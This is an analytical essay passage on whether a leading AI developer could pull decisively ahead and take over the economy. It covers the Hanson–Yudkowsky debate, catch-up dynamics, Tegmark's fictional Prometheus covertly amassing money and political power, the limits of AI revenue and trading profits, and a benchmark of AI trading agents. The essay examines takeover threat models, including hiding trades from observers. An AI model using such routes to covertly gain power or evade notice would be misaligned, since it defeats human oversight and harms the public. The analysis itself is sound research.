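Hanson had started the debate by asking readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists reviewing the business plan of a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It plans to spend millions of dollars improving them in a loop and to keep the results to itself, apart from a few minor patents. It will stay hidden until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

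### Engelbart's head start

The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email, years before almost anyone else had them. The team had a long head start in using computers, the most powerful invention of the century, and a detailed plan for using them, but it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

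Hanson argued that a good tool takes a few big insights and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. A company that keeps its work secret loses most of that help.

He thought that futurists make the same mistake about supplies when they imagine space colonies that produce everything they need. A self-sufficient colony in Antarctica would be much easier to build, yet hardly anyone wants one. Groups that trade are already far ahead of isolated groups, and both become more capable over time.

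Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far ahead the winner of a competition finishes. The margin is larger if past wins help with future ones or if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller if competitors can see each other's work, follow the same standards or buy parts from one another. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, whereas many different groups took up farming and industry. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

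Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* quotes the computer scientist Anders Sandberg, who adds that a project needs more and more specialists as knowledge grows. A small group therefore can't get far ahead in every area without hiring so many specialists that it is no longer small. This objection has become weaker because a developer with millions of copies of a broadly trained model could assign some to every specialty without hiring anyone. The copies would still lack knowledge that other companies have never written down, such as the many tricks that keep a chip factory running well.

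### Why Yudkowsky expected AI to be different

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart never had a chance of taking over the world. Better tools hardly improved their users' brains, which did most of the work. Engelbart's team also bought its chips and electricity from other companies, so it could not make them cheaper. Yudkowsky thought a project's improvements build on each other only in the parts of the process it controls. An AI that does AI research controls much more of the process than Engelbart did. He expected races to become less stable as projects controlled more of the process, even between competitors who started out equal.

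He also expected improvements to stay where they were made because AI systems would be too different to share them. In 2008, researchers could rarely transfer what one AI program had learned to another. People could adopt even fewer of the improvements, since nobody can upgrade a brain's software.

Trade might not keep people involved in the economy. Economists point out that even someone who is worse at everything can usually find something worth selling. Yudkowsky replied that the buyer also has to explain the job and check the result. To a mind much faster than ours, explaining an idea to a person might seem to take a year, and the person's answer would then be slow and unreliable.

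Neither Yudkowsky's nor Hanson's view of AI has held up entirely. Yudkowsky was right to doubt that AI could match people at one demanding job without being able to learn many others. But most language models now share the Transformer design, so companies can often adopt each other's good techniques, as Hanson expected. Yudkowsky also thought it fairly unlikely that researchers with only partial insight would improve AI smoothly up to average human ability, and said it would count somewhat against his view if they did. That is roughly what happened, though it is weaker evidence about the next stage, in which AI makes most of the improvements to AI.

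Near the end of the debate, Hanson asked how many powerful insights into the design of minds were left to find. Even twenty that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it only about a millionfold, or six factors of ten. He thought this was far too little, because he took Yudkowsky to be predicting growth of more than twenty factors of ten within about a week. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind some years of development up to a critical point, then two to six factors of ten before the AI could build things atom by atom. Hanson's twenty insights would have been enough for that. Yudkowsky added that his argument would still work if the takeoff lasted two years.

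### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another when its AI starts to make progress ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. If the rival then speeds up by the same amount, it stays three months behind, which is now equivalent to 30 months of progress at the old pace.

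The leader's advantage in progress equals its lead in time multiplied by its average pace over that time. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. At that pace, a three-month lead for Anthropic would equal about six months of progress at the old pace.

The tenfold example is a little too dramatic because it assumes the speed-up arrives all at once. If the leader's pace had instead doubled every three months, its lead would be worth about 22 months of progress at the old pace when it reached ten times that pace. The rival would already be working at five times the old pace.

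Yudkowsky used an extreme example in which several countries race to run copies of human minds on computers. If the copies think ten thousand times as fast as people, a one-day lead gives the winner about 27 years of research. He said he didn't really believe in this scenario, but used it to show that a lead too short to matter in an ordinary industry could decide who wins a fast enough race. Ord also warns that self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

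The lead may be much smaller outside AI research. In an earlier step of the same story, Yudkowsky imagined one group building self-copying machines a week before anyone else. Those machines could cover the Earth in days, but the group would still have to design weapons, or some other way to govern, before it could take over. A company with AI from 30 months in the future would also have to turn it into products, and some products take years to test and build.

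### How rivals catch up

The arithmetic so far assumes that the rival does all its own work. If it can copy the leader instead, how far it falls behind depends on how long copying takes. A rival that copies everything within a month stays at most a month behind, but when research runs at ten times the old pace, that month is worth ten months of old progress. Copying therefore has to speed up as much as research does, or the gap in progress will grow.

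Published research is the easiest source of ideas, but a company can stop publishing. Even if it doesn't, writing and checking a paper takes weeks or months, a delay that hardly matters when research is slow.

Researchers who change employers bring their methods and their knowledge of which experiments failed, and that knowledge can save a rival a lot of compute. They might become less useful to rivals as AI does more of the research. If Claude designs and runs most of the experiments at Anthropic, a person who leaves may understand only a small part of what the company has learned.

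A rival can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation. This requires access to the leader's model, so a developer can protect its best system by keeping it private. Even with access, a rival can copy the model's abilities more easily than it can learn the research methods that produced them.

Theft is a more serious threat to a leader's advantage, because a thief can copy a trained model without understanding how it was made. If progress were ten times as fast as it is now, a stolen model that nobody improved would be as outdated after one month as a model is now after ten. But a model good enough to improve itself could keep doing so for the thief. A thief with as much compute as the leader would be nearly level from the day of the theft.

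Suppliers narrow the gap between developers because they want more than one customer. Better chips from Nvidia or TSMC help every developer that can buy them. Investors may also want more than one winner. Google and Amazon have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic while building their own models. Hanson had suggested deals like these to make losing more tolerable, and thought they would also encourage companies to share information.

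How much secrecy matters depends on what is left to discover. Yudkowsky thought that in some technologies nobody would pull far ahead even if everyone kept secrets, while in others one group would dominate unless they all shared. He found AI more worrying because he thought a single discovery could put one group far ahead even after years of sharing. Hanson worried that this belief could be self-fulfilling. If developers or governments think only one of them can win, they stop trading and sharing, and a gap that might have stayed small grows.

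### How close the race is now

In autumn 2026, the lead in a prominent ranking of AI models changed hands at least twice within a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was first on 1 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, introduced a new version of the ranking, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. The next day it announced that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, had taken first place. Anthropic regained first place in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which has 65 points in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

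A company can gain some of these points by letting its model compute for longer. Opus 5.5 scores only 35 at its lowest effort setting, at about a tenth of the cost per task. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in October looks very small by comparison. Fable 5.2 is further ahead, but each task costs $26.54, compared with $10.04 for Opus 5.5. In the October ranking, six different models each came first on at least one of the nine tests, so no company was best at everything.

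Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are clearly behind. The best one in Artificial Analysis's October ranking, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, which was 12 points below the leader, and its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could download scored 32. In the previous version of the ranking, the best open-weight model was only 3 points behind the leader. The change may be due more to the tests than to the models, because Artificial Analysis made most of the new version from private material. But one of the widest gaps was in scientific research tasks, which test the kinds of skill a follower would need to start its own self-improvement loop. The best downloadable model scored 13% on these tasks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

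These scores don't convert directly into months, and they cover only models that companies chose to show. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. The public race could therefore look close while one company was well ahead in private, or look uneven only because one company was more cautious about releasing its best work. At least two companies apparently have such models, which is slight evidence against one having already pulled far ahead of the rest.

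Secrecy also costs money. UberTool planned to spend millions before it sold anything important, but AI companies need far more. Chan and colleagues report that these companies are spending a larger share of the American economy than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A company spending on that scale can hide its methods but not its existence, and it eventually has to earn some of the money back.

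### The Omega team

Max Tegmark describes one way an AI could earn money in the fictional opening of *Life 3.0* (2017). A group called the Omega team, inside a large technology company, secretly builds an AI named Prometheus that is especially good at programming other AI systems. Prometheus redesigns itself several times in a day. The team then sells its work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and runs it on computers rented from Amazon.

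This earns more than it costs because buyers pay human rates for work that Prometheus does cheaply. But the site has a limited number of jobs, and the team can't earn more than about a million dollars a day there without attracting attention. It moves on to animated films and series, which Prometheus can make without actors or studios. Later it sells new technology through a network of seemingly independent companies, which employ ordinary people to build and test Prometheus's designs. The team then uses its money and its own news channels to gain political power, and eventually controls a world government.

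Tegmark's story is useful because it specifies how Prometheus makes money. It sells labour until it runs out of buyers, then goods that exist only as data, and then physical products. But the Omega team has no serious competitor at any stage. If a second company had a similar AI and offered the same small jobs for half the price, the team would have to cut its own price. With enough competitors, the price would fall close to the cost of running the computers, and customers would get most of the benefit.

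The plan also works only if nobody notices. A company producing a large share of the world's films and inventions would have to pay taxes, hire people and deal with banks. Even if its front companies hid their owner, competitors would want to know how they produced so much.

### From freelance work to the whole economy

AI can now do far more paid work than it could when Tegmark wrote the story. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. So one company can be much further ahead on paid work than it appears in a general ranking, at least until its rivals' next release. Customers would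 still have to reject or repair more than half of Fable 5.2's projects.

Sales have also grown very quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reported that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, rose 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year and made up a rising share of the total. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, from October 2026, Todd estimated that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion a year by July.

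If that revenue grew fourfold every year, it would reach the scale of the world economy in about five years:

| Years from now | Annual revenue | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion | |
| 1 | $400 billion | |
| 2 | $1.6 trillion | more than twice the sales of today's largest company |
| 3 | $6.4 trillion | |
| 4 | $26 trillion | a little less than the American economy |
| 5 | $102 trillion | the world economy is about $120 trillion |

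With eightfold growth it would take less than three and a half years. Neither calculation is a forecast. Both compare sales with output, although a company's sales include what it pays suppliers, and both treat two competing companies as one. They also assume the world economy stays at its present size, which would be odd if AI were doing much of its work. But the table shows when the trend has to break if the economy doesn't grow much. Two more years of it would be extraordinary but possible, while five would leave almost nothing for anyone else to sell.

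### Why the trend would break

Competition could keep any one system from pulling far ahead. In the October ranking, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task, so Anthropic can charge much more only for work where those four points matter.

Competition could greatly reduce the revenue from AI. Todd gives the example of an hour-long programming task that AI does for $0.30 and a person would do for $30. Workers earn roughly half of the world's income, or about $60 trillion a year. If AI did all of their work at a hundredth of the price, its sellers would earn only $600 billion, which fourfold growth would reach in about 16 months. People would buy more work at that price, but they would have to buy a hundred times as much to bring the total back to $60 trillion. A company without competitors could charge much closer to $30,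 so almost all of a dominant AI company's revenue would depend on its lead rather than on AI simply being able to do the work.

A shortage of compute would push prices up. Todd estimates that all the world's AI chips could do the work of about 100 million people with the abilities of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. That is only about 3% of the world's workers. Compute prices usually fall by about 30% a year, but they rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost about $2 an hour at the time. Todd thinks the price could approach an American office worker's wage, about $50 an hour, if AI became as useful as a human remote worker while chips stayed scarce.

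High prices would help AI developers that own their chips, but those that rent would have to pay much of the extra revenue to the chips' owners. Chipmakers and power companies could also raise their prices. Fourfold annual revenue growth would still be hard to sustain. If the supply of AI computing doubled every year, revenue per unit of computing would also have to double every year, reaching 32 times its starting level after five years. An H100 that earns $2 an hour would have to earn $64.

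A developer could try to avoid these limits by using its best AI only for itself, as UberTool planned, and selling the finished products. It would then keep the profit that its customers now make, and rivals could not distil its model. This could work quickly for software and films. In most other industries, the developer would also need factories, licences, shops and people who trusted its products. Its former business customers would become competitors, with good reason to help its rivals or ask their governments for protection.

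Antitrust law gives governments one way to respond, but it is slow and does not ban every monopoly. In the United States, a company may have a monopoly if it got there by making a better product. It breaks the law if it gains or keeps the monopoly by unfairly shutting out competitors. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and decided in September 2025 what it had to change. The case took nearly five years to reach that decision. In the table, AI revenue would reach the scale of the world economy in about the same time.

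Governments can act faster when they see a threat to national security. They can block chip exports, refuse permission for data centres or seize a company. During the 2008 debate, the researcher Carl Shulman thought that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would probably nationalise a company that had pulled far ahead in AI. US law gives regulators no general power to stop a dangerous model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals in Congress that would create one, but none had become law by 4 December 2026.

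Nationalisation would stop the company from dominating the economy, but the state could then use the company's lead itself. Tomasik notes that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use them to destroy the Soviet Union. But a monopoly on superhuman AI might last longer, because AI would allow much better surveillance and control. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might take or threaten pre-emptive action.

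They also point out that checks on power work only while no one can vastly out-think and outperform everyone else. A government therefore has the most influence over a leading company early on, when the company still needs permission to build, chips from abroad and customers who have other options. If the lead grew as fast as in the tenfold example, officials who took three months to agree on a response would face a company whose AI was two and a half years more advanced than when they started.

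## How better prediction turns into money in financial markets, and where it stops

The argument's third premise is that a leading AI could turn its lead into wealth through markets. Trading looks like the easiest way to do this, because a trader can start with just money and a better forecast, without factories, shops or customers.

But a correct forecast earns extra profit only if the price doesn't already reflect it. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that a company's new drug will succeed. If other investors expect the same, the share price is already high and the AI makes nothing extra by buying.

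### Why some mispricing has to remain

Economists call a market efficient if prices already reflect the available information so well that nobody can use it to earn alpha. Alpha is the return beyond what exposure to the market and to known investment styles would have earned. In a perfectly efficient market, a superintelligence would earn no more alpha than someone picking shares at random.

No market can be perfectly efficient if research costs money, as the economists Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* in 1980. If prices already reflected everything research could find, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so people would stop doing it. Prices would then reflect none of that information, and anyone who did a little research could make money. The market settles in between, with just enough mispricing to cover the cost of research.

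In their model, traders can pay to learn one part of an asset's return in advance, but nobody can learn the rest. Traders who pay tend to buy when the asset is too cheap and sell when it is too expensive, mostly at the expense of those who don't pay. The others can infer some of this information from the price, but not all of it, because the price also moves for unrelated reasons.

Each informed trader earns less as more people pay the fee, because the price reveals more of their information and fewer uninformed traders are left to profit from. In equilibrium, a trader who sees only the price faces e^(2ac) times as much uncertainty, measured as variance, as one who paid, where c is the fee and a is how strongly traders dislike risk. As the fee falls towards zero, this ratio falls towards 1 and the informed traders' advantage disappears.

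AI could therefore either reduce or increase the profits available from better prediction. If everyone can rent a good AI analyst, research gets cheaper, prices get more accurate and there is less profit for anyone to make. But if one company has a far better AI than everyone else, it can profit by trading against a whole market of less informed traders. The third premise requires the second situation, so it depends heavily on the leader staying ahead.

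### How fast an edge can grow

Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) calculates how fast a gambler with better information can get rich. In its example, a private wire carries baseball results to a gambler who can still bet at the original odds. If the teams are evenly matched and the wire is never wrong, the gambler should stake everything on each bet, which doubles his money each time and multiplies it about a million times after twenty bets.

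If the wire is right only 55% of the time and the gambler stakes everything on every bet, he has about a 1 in 400 chance of surviving ten bets. His average result is still high because the rare survivor has 1,024 times his original money, but he will certainly go broke if he keeps playing.

Kelly's answer was to choose the stake that makes capital grow fastest in the long run. If a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of b dollars for each dollar staked, the best fraction of capital to stake is

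f = (bp − (1 − p)) / b

This rule is now called the Kelly criterion. With a 55% chance at even odds, b is 1 and the gambler should stake 10%. Average growth per bet is then

0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. Capital doubles in about 138 bets, and $1 million becomes $1 trillion in about 2,760. A trader who found ten such bets every trading day, and could make them one after another, would need little more than a year.

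Kelly also showed that at fair odds this growth rate, measured in doublings of capital per bet, equals the number of bits of information the gambler has about the result. A perfect wire supplies one bit per game, so capital doubles every game. A wire that is right 55% of the time supplies only about 0.0072 bits per game, so each doubling takes about 138 games.

In a real market, the odds already contain other people's information. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a betting test for AI models, give a version of the formula that allows for this:

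growth = D(truth, market) − D(truth, trader)

D is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Capital grows only if the trader's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's, so even a very accurate trader gets no growth if the market is equally accurate.

Overconfidence can cancel a real advantage. Suppose the true chance of winning is 55%, the market's odds imply 50%, and a trader believes it is 60%. The trader is right that the bet is good, but their estimate is as far from the truth as the market's. Under Kelly's rule, this trader would stake 20% of their capital on each bet, and their capital would slowly shrink. Staking 5% would have given about three-quarters of the best possible growth. Grady and colleagues describe how Bill Benter, who used a computer model to bet on horse races in Hong Kong, deliberately staked less than the Kelly amount because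 the model's estimates could be wrong.

Fees matter a lot too. The football odds that Grady and colleagues used include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%. With that margin on an otherwise even bet, a gambler who wins 55% of the time needs more than 600 bets to double his money, compared with 138 without the margin.

### When the trader moves the price

Unlike Kelly's gambler, who can always reinvest his winnings at the same odds, a large trader gets worse prices as he trades more, because buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. Benter's bets at the racetrack worsened his own odds in the same way. In the stock market, traders split a large order into many small ones, but each still moves the price a little. For very large orders, this price impact becomes the main cost of trading, according to *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets*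 (2011).

Its size follows a surprisingly simple rule:

price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

Daily volatility is roughly how much a share's price moves on a typical day. An order four times as large moves the price about twice as much.

The best evidence for the square-root law of price impact comes from *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), a study of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. The exponent, estimated separately for 2,299 sets of stock data, averaged 0.489, very close to the 0.5 of a square root. The estimates varied little more than chance would explain. The average for 1,293 active traders was 0.493, though their strategies must have differed a great deal. An AI is therefore unlikely to escape the rule just by splitting its orders more cleverly.

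Suppose an AI has an edge of 0.5%, meaning that it expects to gain 0.5% on a share before price impact, and the share's daily volatility is 2%. If its order makes up a fraction x of the day's trading, its gain per dollar is

0.5% − 2% × √x

This falls to zero when x is 6.25%. Total profit peaks when the order is about 2.8% of the day's trading, where impact cancels two-thirds of the edge. If investors trade $1 billion of the share in a day, the most profitable order is about $28 million and earns about $46,000.

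To estimate a yearly total for the US market, suppose the AI finds an equally good opportunity in every stock on every trading day. Investors traded an average of $933.5 billion of US shares a day in August 2026, according to Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026). At that volume, the AI would make about $43 million a day, or $11 billion a year. At the record $1.29 trillion a day that Rosenblatt reported for June, it would make about $15 billion a year.

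An edge of 0.5% is already very good. If the share moved exactly 2% up or down every day, the AI would have to predict the direction correctly 62.5% of the time to achieve this. The table uses August's volume to show what happens if the AI is right more or less often.

| How often the AI is right | Edge before impact | Best order, as a share of daily volume | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2% | 0.4% | $0.7 billion |
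| 62.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% | $11 billion |
| 75% | 1% | 11% | $87 billion |
| 100% | 2% | 44% | $700 billion |

Doubling the edge makes the maximum profit eight times as large, because the AI earns twice as much per dollar and can trade four times as many dollars. So no fixed ceiling on trading profits applies to every forecaster. But the last row is almost impossible, since it requires perfect foresight about every share and other traders who keep selling to whoever has that foresight.

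The dollar figures are also rough because the formula should include a multiplier, which the example sets to 1. Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.84 across stocks and 1.5 across traders. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026), Vasaikar estimated 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after a correction for mixing up different traders' orders. The maximum profit is inversely proportional to the square of the multiplier, so the $11 billion would be about $5 billion at 1.5 and $94 billion at 0.34. The example also overstates the AI's costs by applying the full impact to every share it buys, and understates them by leaving out the cost of selling those shares.

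Once a trader reaches the limit of what a market can absorb, whatever that limit is, reinvesting profits there no longer increases them, so the trader's money grows linearly instead of exponentially. Kelly described a gambler in the same position, whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but doesn't let him reinvest his winnings. At $11 billion a year, making $1 trillion would take about 90 years.

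Profits could still grow quickly at first, because small orders barely move prices. Trading would therefore help a project with little money much more than a company that already spends billions on chips.

### The best human record

Medallion, the most successful trading fund on record, ran into limits of this kind. It belongs to Renaissance Technologies, a company founded by the mathematician Jim Simons that trades using computer models. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018.

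If $1 million had grown by even 60% a year for those 31 years, it would have become about $2 trillion, but Medallion made a little over $100 billion in total. It stopped taking new outside investors in 1993 and returned the last of the outsiders' money by about 2005. Since then it has mostly served the company's staff and has paid out profits to stay at around $10 billion.

Medallion's staff had a strong reason to let their money compound in the fund if they could. They took it out instead, which is strong evidence that more capital would have earned much lower returns. Renaissance's larger funds for outsiders, which hold shares for longer, have performed much worse.

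The largest trading firms make more than Medallion. Jane Street earned about $20.5 billion in net trading revenue in 2024, and more than that in the first nine months of 2025. Citadel Securities earned almost $10 billion in 2024. Much of this comes from market making, which means constantly offering to both buy and sell, and earning the small difference between the two prices. The firms also trade in many markets besides US shares, so their revenues don't confirm the $11 billion in the example. But they show that very good traders with excellent computers can earn tens of billions of dollars a year without coming close to controlling the economy.

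### How much better forecasts could get

A superhuman forecaster might do far better than Medallion, especially since profit rises steeply with the edge. That depends largely on how predictable prices are. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala considers the argument that the world is too complicated and noisy for extra intelligence to help much. Small errors in weather measurements, for example, grow until the forecast is useless. In many systems, predicting further ahead takes exponentially more measurements.

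Share prices look especially hard to predict. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who counted the future value of individual stocks among the things that experts have practically no valid way to predict. But they were writing about whether to trust an expert's intuition, and the Medallion fund's record suggests that computers can find patterns that intuition misses.

Sotala answers that even if prediction has limits, humans may be far from them. In a forecasting tournament about world events, the best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. They had no special access to information, and some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. The article's 2016 draft adds that how predictable something is depends on who is predicting it. For example, weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had better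 theories.

This is a good argument against assuming that people have already reached the limit, but weather is a poor model for markets because better forecasts don't change the weather. In a market, people trade on a better forecast until the price has moved and the opportunity is gone, so the next forecaster has to find something harder. The tournament is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its winners had to beat other people's guesses, not a price set by professional traders with money at stake.

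Forecasts over a longer period could be worth much more than daily ones. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that a share will rise 10% more within a year than other investors expect. With the same impact formula, the most profitable order is about eleven times the share's daily volume, and it earns 37% of one day's volume. Trading on the 0.5% edge in that share every day for a year would earn only 1.2% of one day's volume, so matching the profit from the single one-year forecast would take about 32 years.

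An order that large requires extrapolating the formula a long way, and the AI might have to wait most of the year for its profit. Long-range forecasting is also harder to learn. Sotala explains that people become good at predicting something when they get quick and clear feedback, and a yearly forecast provides only one result a year. If a takeoff lasts only three months, the profit from a one-year bet would come too late to help the AI win.

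### Rivals and imitators

The calculations so far give one AI the whole opportunity. If several AI systems find the same mispricing, their orders push the price in the same direction and they all pay for the combined impact. Suppose each knows how many rivals it has and chooses its order to maximise its own profit. With the 0.5% edge, the results are:

| AI systems with the same edge | Their combined share of daily volume | Combined yearly profit | Profit for each |
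|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | $10.9 billion | $10.9 billion |
| 2 | 4.0% | $9.4 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 5 | 5.2% | $5.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 10 | 5.7% | $3.2 billion | $0.3 billion |

With five systems, each earns about a tenth of what one would earn alone. Profits would fall less if the systems found different mispricings, but models trained on similar data might well find the same ones. A system that is slightly better than all the others can therefore earn far more than one that only matches them.

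Less capable traders can also learn from the leader's orders. Exchanges publish trades without names, and Vasaikar used those for Apple shares to reconstruct what looked like 1,012 large orders over 20 trading days. The price moved in the direction of the order 86% of the time, compared with about half the time when Vasaikar assigned directions at random. Buying also tended to follow buying, and selling to follow selling. A fast trader who noticed a large buy order early could buy before it was completed, making the remaining shares more expensive.

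An AI could hide by trading irregularly or using several brokers. Vasaikar's method probably helps show why this might work, since it often combines orders from different traders into one. But an AI that trades large amounts can't hide completely, because its effect on the price gives other traders a clue. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, uninformed traders could learn part of what informed traders knew from the price alone.

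### What regulators could stop

In the United States, anyone may trade on a forecast made from public information, including a superhuman forecaster. It would still have to trade through brokers and exchanges that can refuse its orders. Investors who acquire more than 5% of a listed company generally have to disclose the stake, so other investors learn of it. Exchanges also pause trading in all shares if the main index falls 7% in a day.

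Regulators can act quickly when they suspect manipulation, meaning trades intended to create a false price. In July 2025, India's securities regulator barred Jane Street from the country's markets. It accused the firm of pushing a share index up and down to profit from bets on it, and ordered the firm to hand over about $570 million. Jane Street denied the accusation but deposited the money, and the regulator then lifted the ban.

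An AI whose orders made up 44% of all trading would run into this problem constantly, since it could hardly trade without moving prices. Even if every forecast were honest, a regulator would struggle to tell which price movements the AI had predicted and which it had caused. A government would probably also object if one company kept taking hundreds of billions of dollars a year from other investors, many of them pension funds.

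### Profit that someone else has to lose

Shares become more valuable over time mainly because companies make things that people want to buy. An investor can get that return by owning a small part of every company. Trading better than other people only changes how the total return is divided among investors. If an AI buys a share for $100 that is worth $105, it gains the $5 that the seller gave up. Before costs, investors' gains and losses relative to the market add up to zero.

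Trading is useful because market makers let people buy and sell whenever they like, and accurate prices help investors put money into better companies. But an AI that earned its money by outguessing other traders would need a steady supply of people willing to lose to it.

Those people could stop trading. Someone who buys a fund that holds the whole market and keeps it for thirty years hardly ever trades, so a superhuman trader can win almost nothing from them. If an AI kept winning, more investors would probably buy and hold such funds, and the trading volume that its profits depended on would shrink.

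Unlike trading profit, revenue from selling something useful can keep growing without anyone having to lose, because customers gain too and have a reason to come back. Todd estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is about nine times the yearly trading profit in the main example.

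## How AI systems have done as traders and forecasters

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best people, but no public test has shown that they can reliably beat the stock market. These findings are compatible because, to beat the market, a trader has to be more accurate than the market price.

### Six models in three markets

The most careful test of AI stock traders so far is rta-bench-1, from November 2026. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six language models from four companies through three periods of the US stock market: the rising market of 2026, the slow fall of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. (Beta is exposure to the market as a whole.)

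Each model started with an imaginary $100,000 and could hold shares in up to ten of 56 large companies. After every fifth trading day, it received prices, indicators and recent headlines and replied with a list of orders. The simulation filled them at the next morning's opening prices and charged trading costs.

Wang did 91 runs because the same model can trade quite differently from run to run. Two runs that differed only in their random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run per model would mean very little.

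Wang then calculated how much each model would have earned just from its exposure to the market and to three well-known investing styles: small companies, growth companies and recent winners. These exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. None of the 91 runs had statistically significant alpha, the return left after subtracting what these exposures explain. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

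In another test, Wang replaced the share in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day. A model with no skill at picking shares would on average land at the 50th percentile of these random versions, and the models Wang tested landed at the 54th.

All six models lost less than the market in 2022, but this is weak evidence of skill because they kept more than half their money in cash. In 2020 they timed the market badly. When prices peaked in February, shares made up 69% of their portfolios on average. The models had cut that to 14% by the time the market hit bottom a month later, and they were back up to only 42% when June ended, by which time they had missed most of the recovery. The best model gained 25.4% that year, compared with 67.4% for a simple trend-following rule that makes no forecasts.

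The test could easily have missed a good trader in any single run. A year of daily returns is so noisy that alpha had to be about 14% a year to be statistically significant, and half that would be a very good result for most fund managers. The average over all the runs is stronger evidence against trading skill, because its interval extends only slightly above zero.

But this evidence comes from fairly weak traders. The models ranged from a tiny version of Meta's Llama to mid-sized commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. They made each decision in a single reply, without tools, long memory or private data. They were much better at following instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain markets, it reduced the share it held in stocks by about 30 percentage points. Wang therefore recommends that people supply the trading idea and use the AI to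 carry it out.

### How a wrong date creates a profit

Anyone who tests a trader on past data has to make sure that it can't use information from after each trade, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a company announces excellent results at 16:05, five minutes after the New York market closes. Many tests match headlines to prices by date, so they pair this headline with that day's 16:00 price. The simulated trader then buys at a price from before the news came out and profits from the whole jump the next day.

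Wang measured the effect with a simple rule on data from 2026. The rule was to buy a share for one day after its company beat expectations or raised its outlook, and to bet against it after a miss or a cut. When headlines were matched to prices by date alone, the rule gained 0.32% per trade. With the real publication times, and the next opening price as the earliest available, it lost 0.067% per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on those headlines appeared to gain 1.03% each but actually lost 0.083%.

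A real edge of 0.32% per trade would be very valuable, since an edge of 0.5% was enough to make $11 billion a year in the earlier example. A timestamp that is wrong by a few minutes can therefore make a trading strategy look world-class.

Prices also adjusted to news quickly. For ten heavily reported companies, prices moved 0.40% in the direction of earnings news in about the first hour. Trades made after that earned no return that Wang could distinguish from chance. When Wang took the headlines away from two of the models, or gave them headlines about the wrong company, their returns did not measurably change.

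A model may also remember the test period from its training. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly named the direction of 75% of the share price moves Wang asked about from 2022. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. This didn't help it trade. When Wang showed the models real names and dates, they mostly held more shares. A more capable model might make better use of what it remembers, so good results from years before a model's training ended deserve suspicion.

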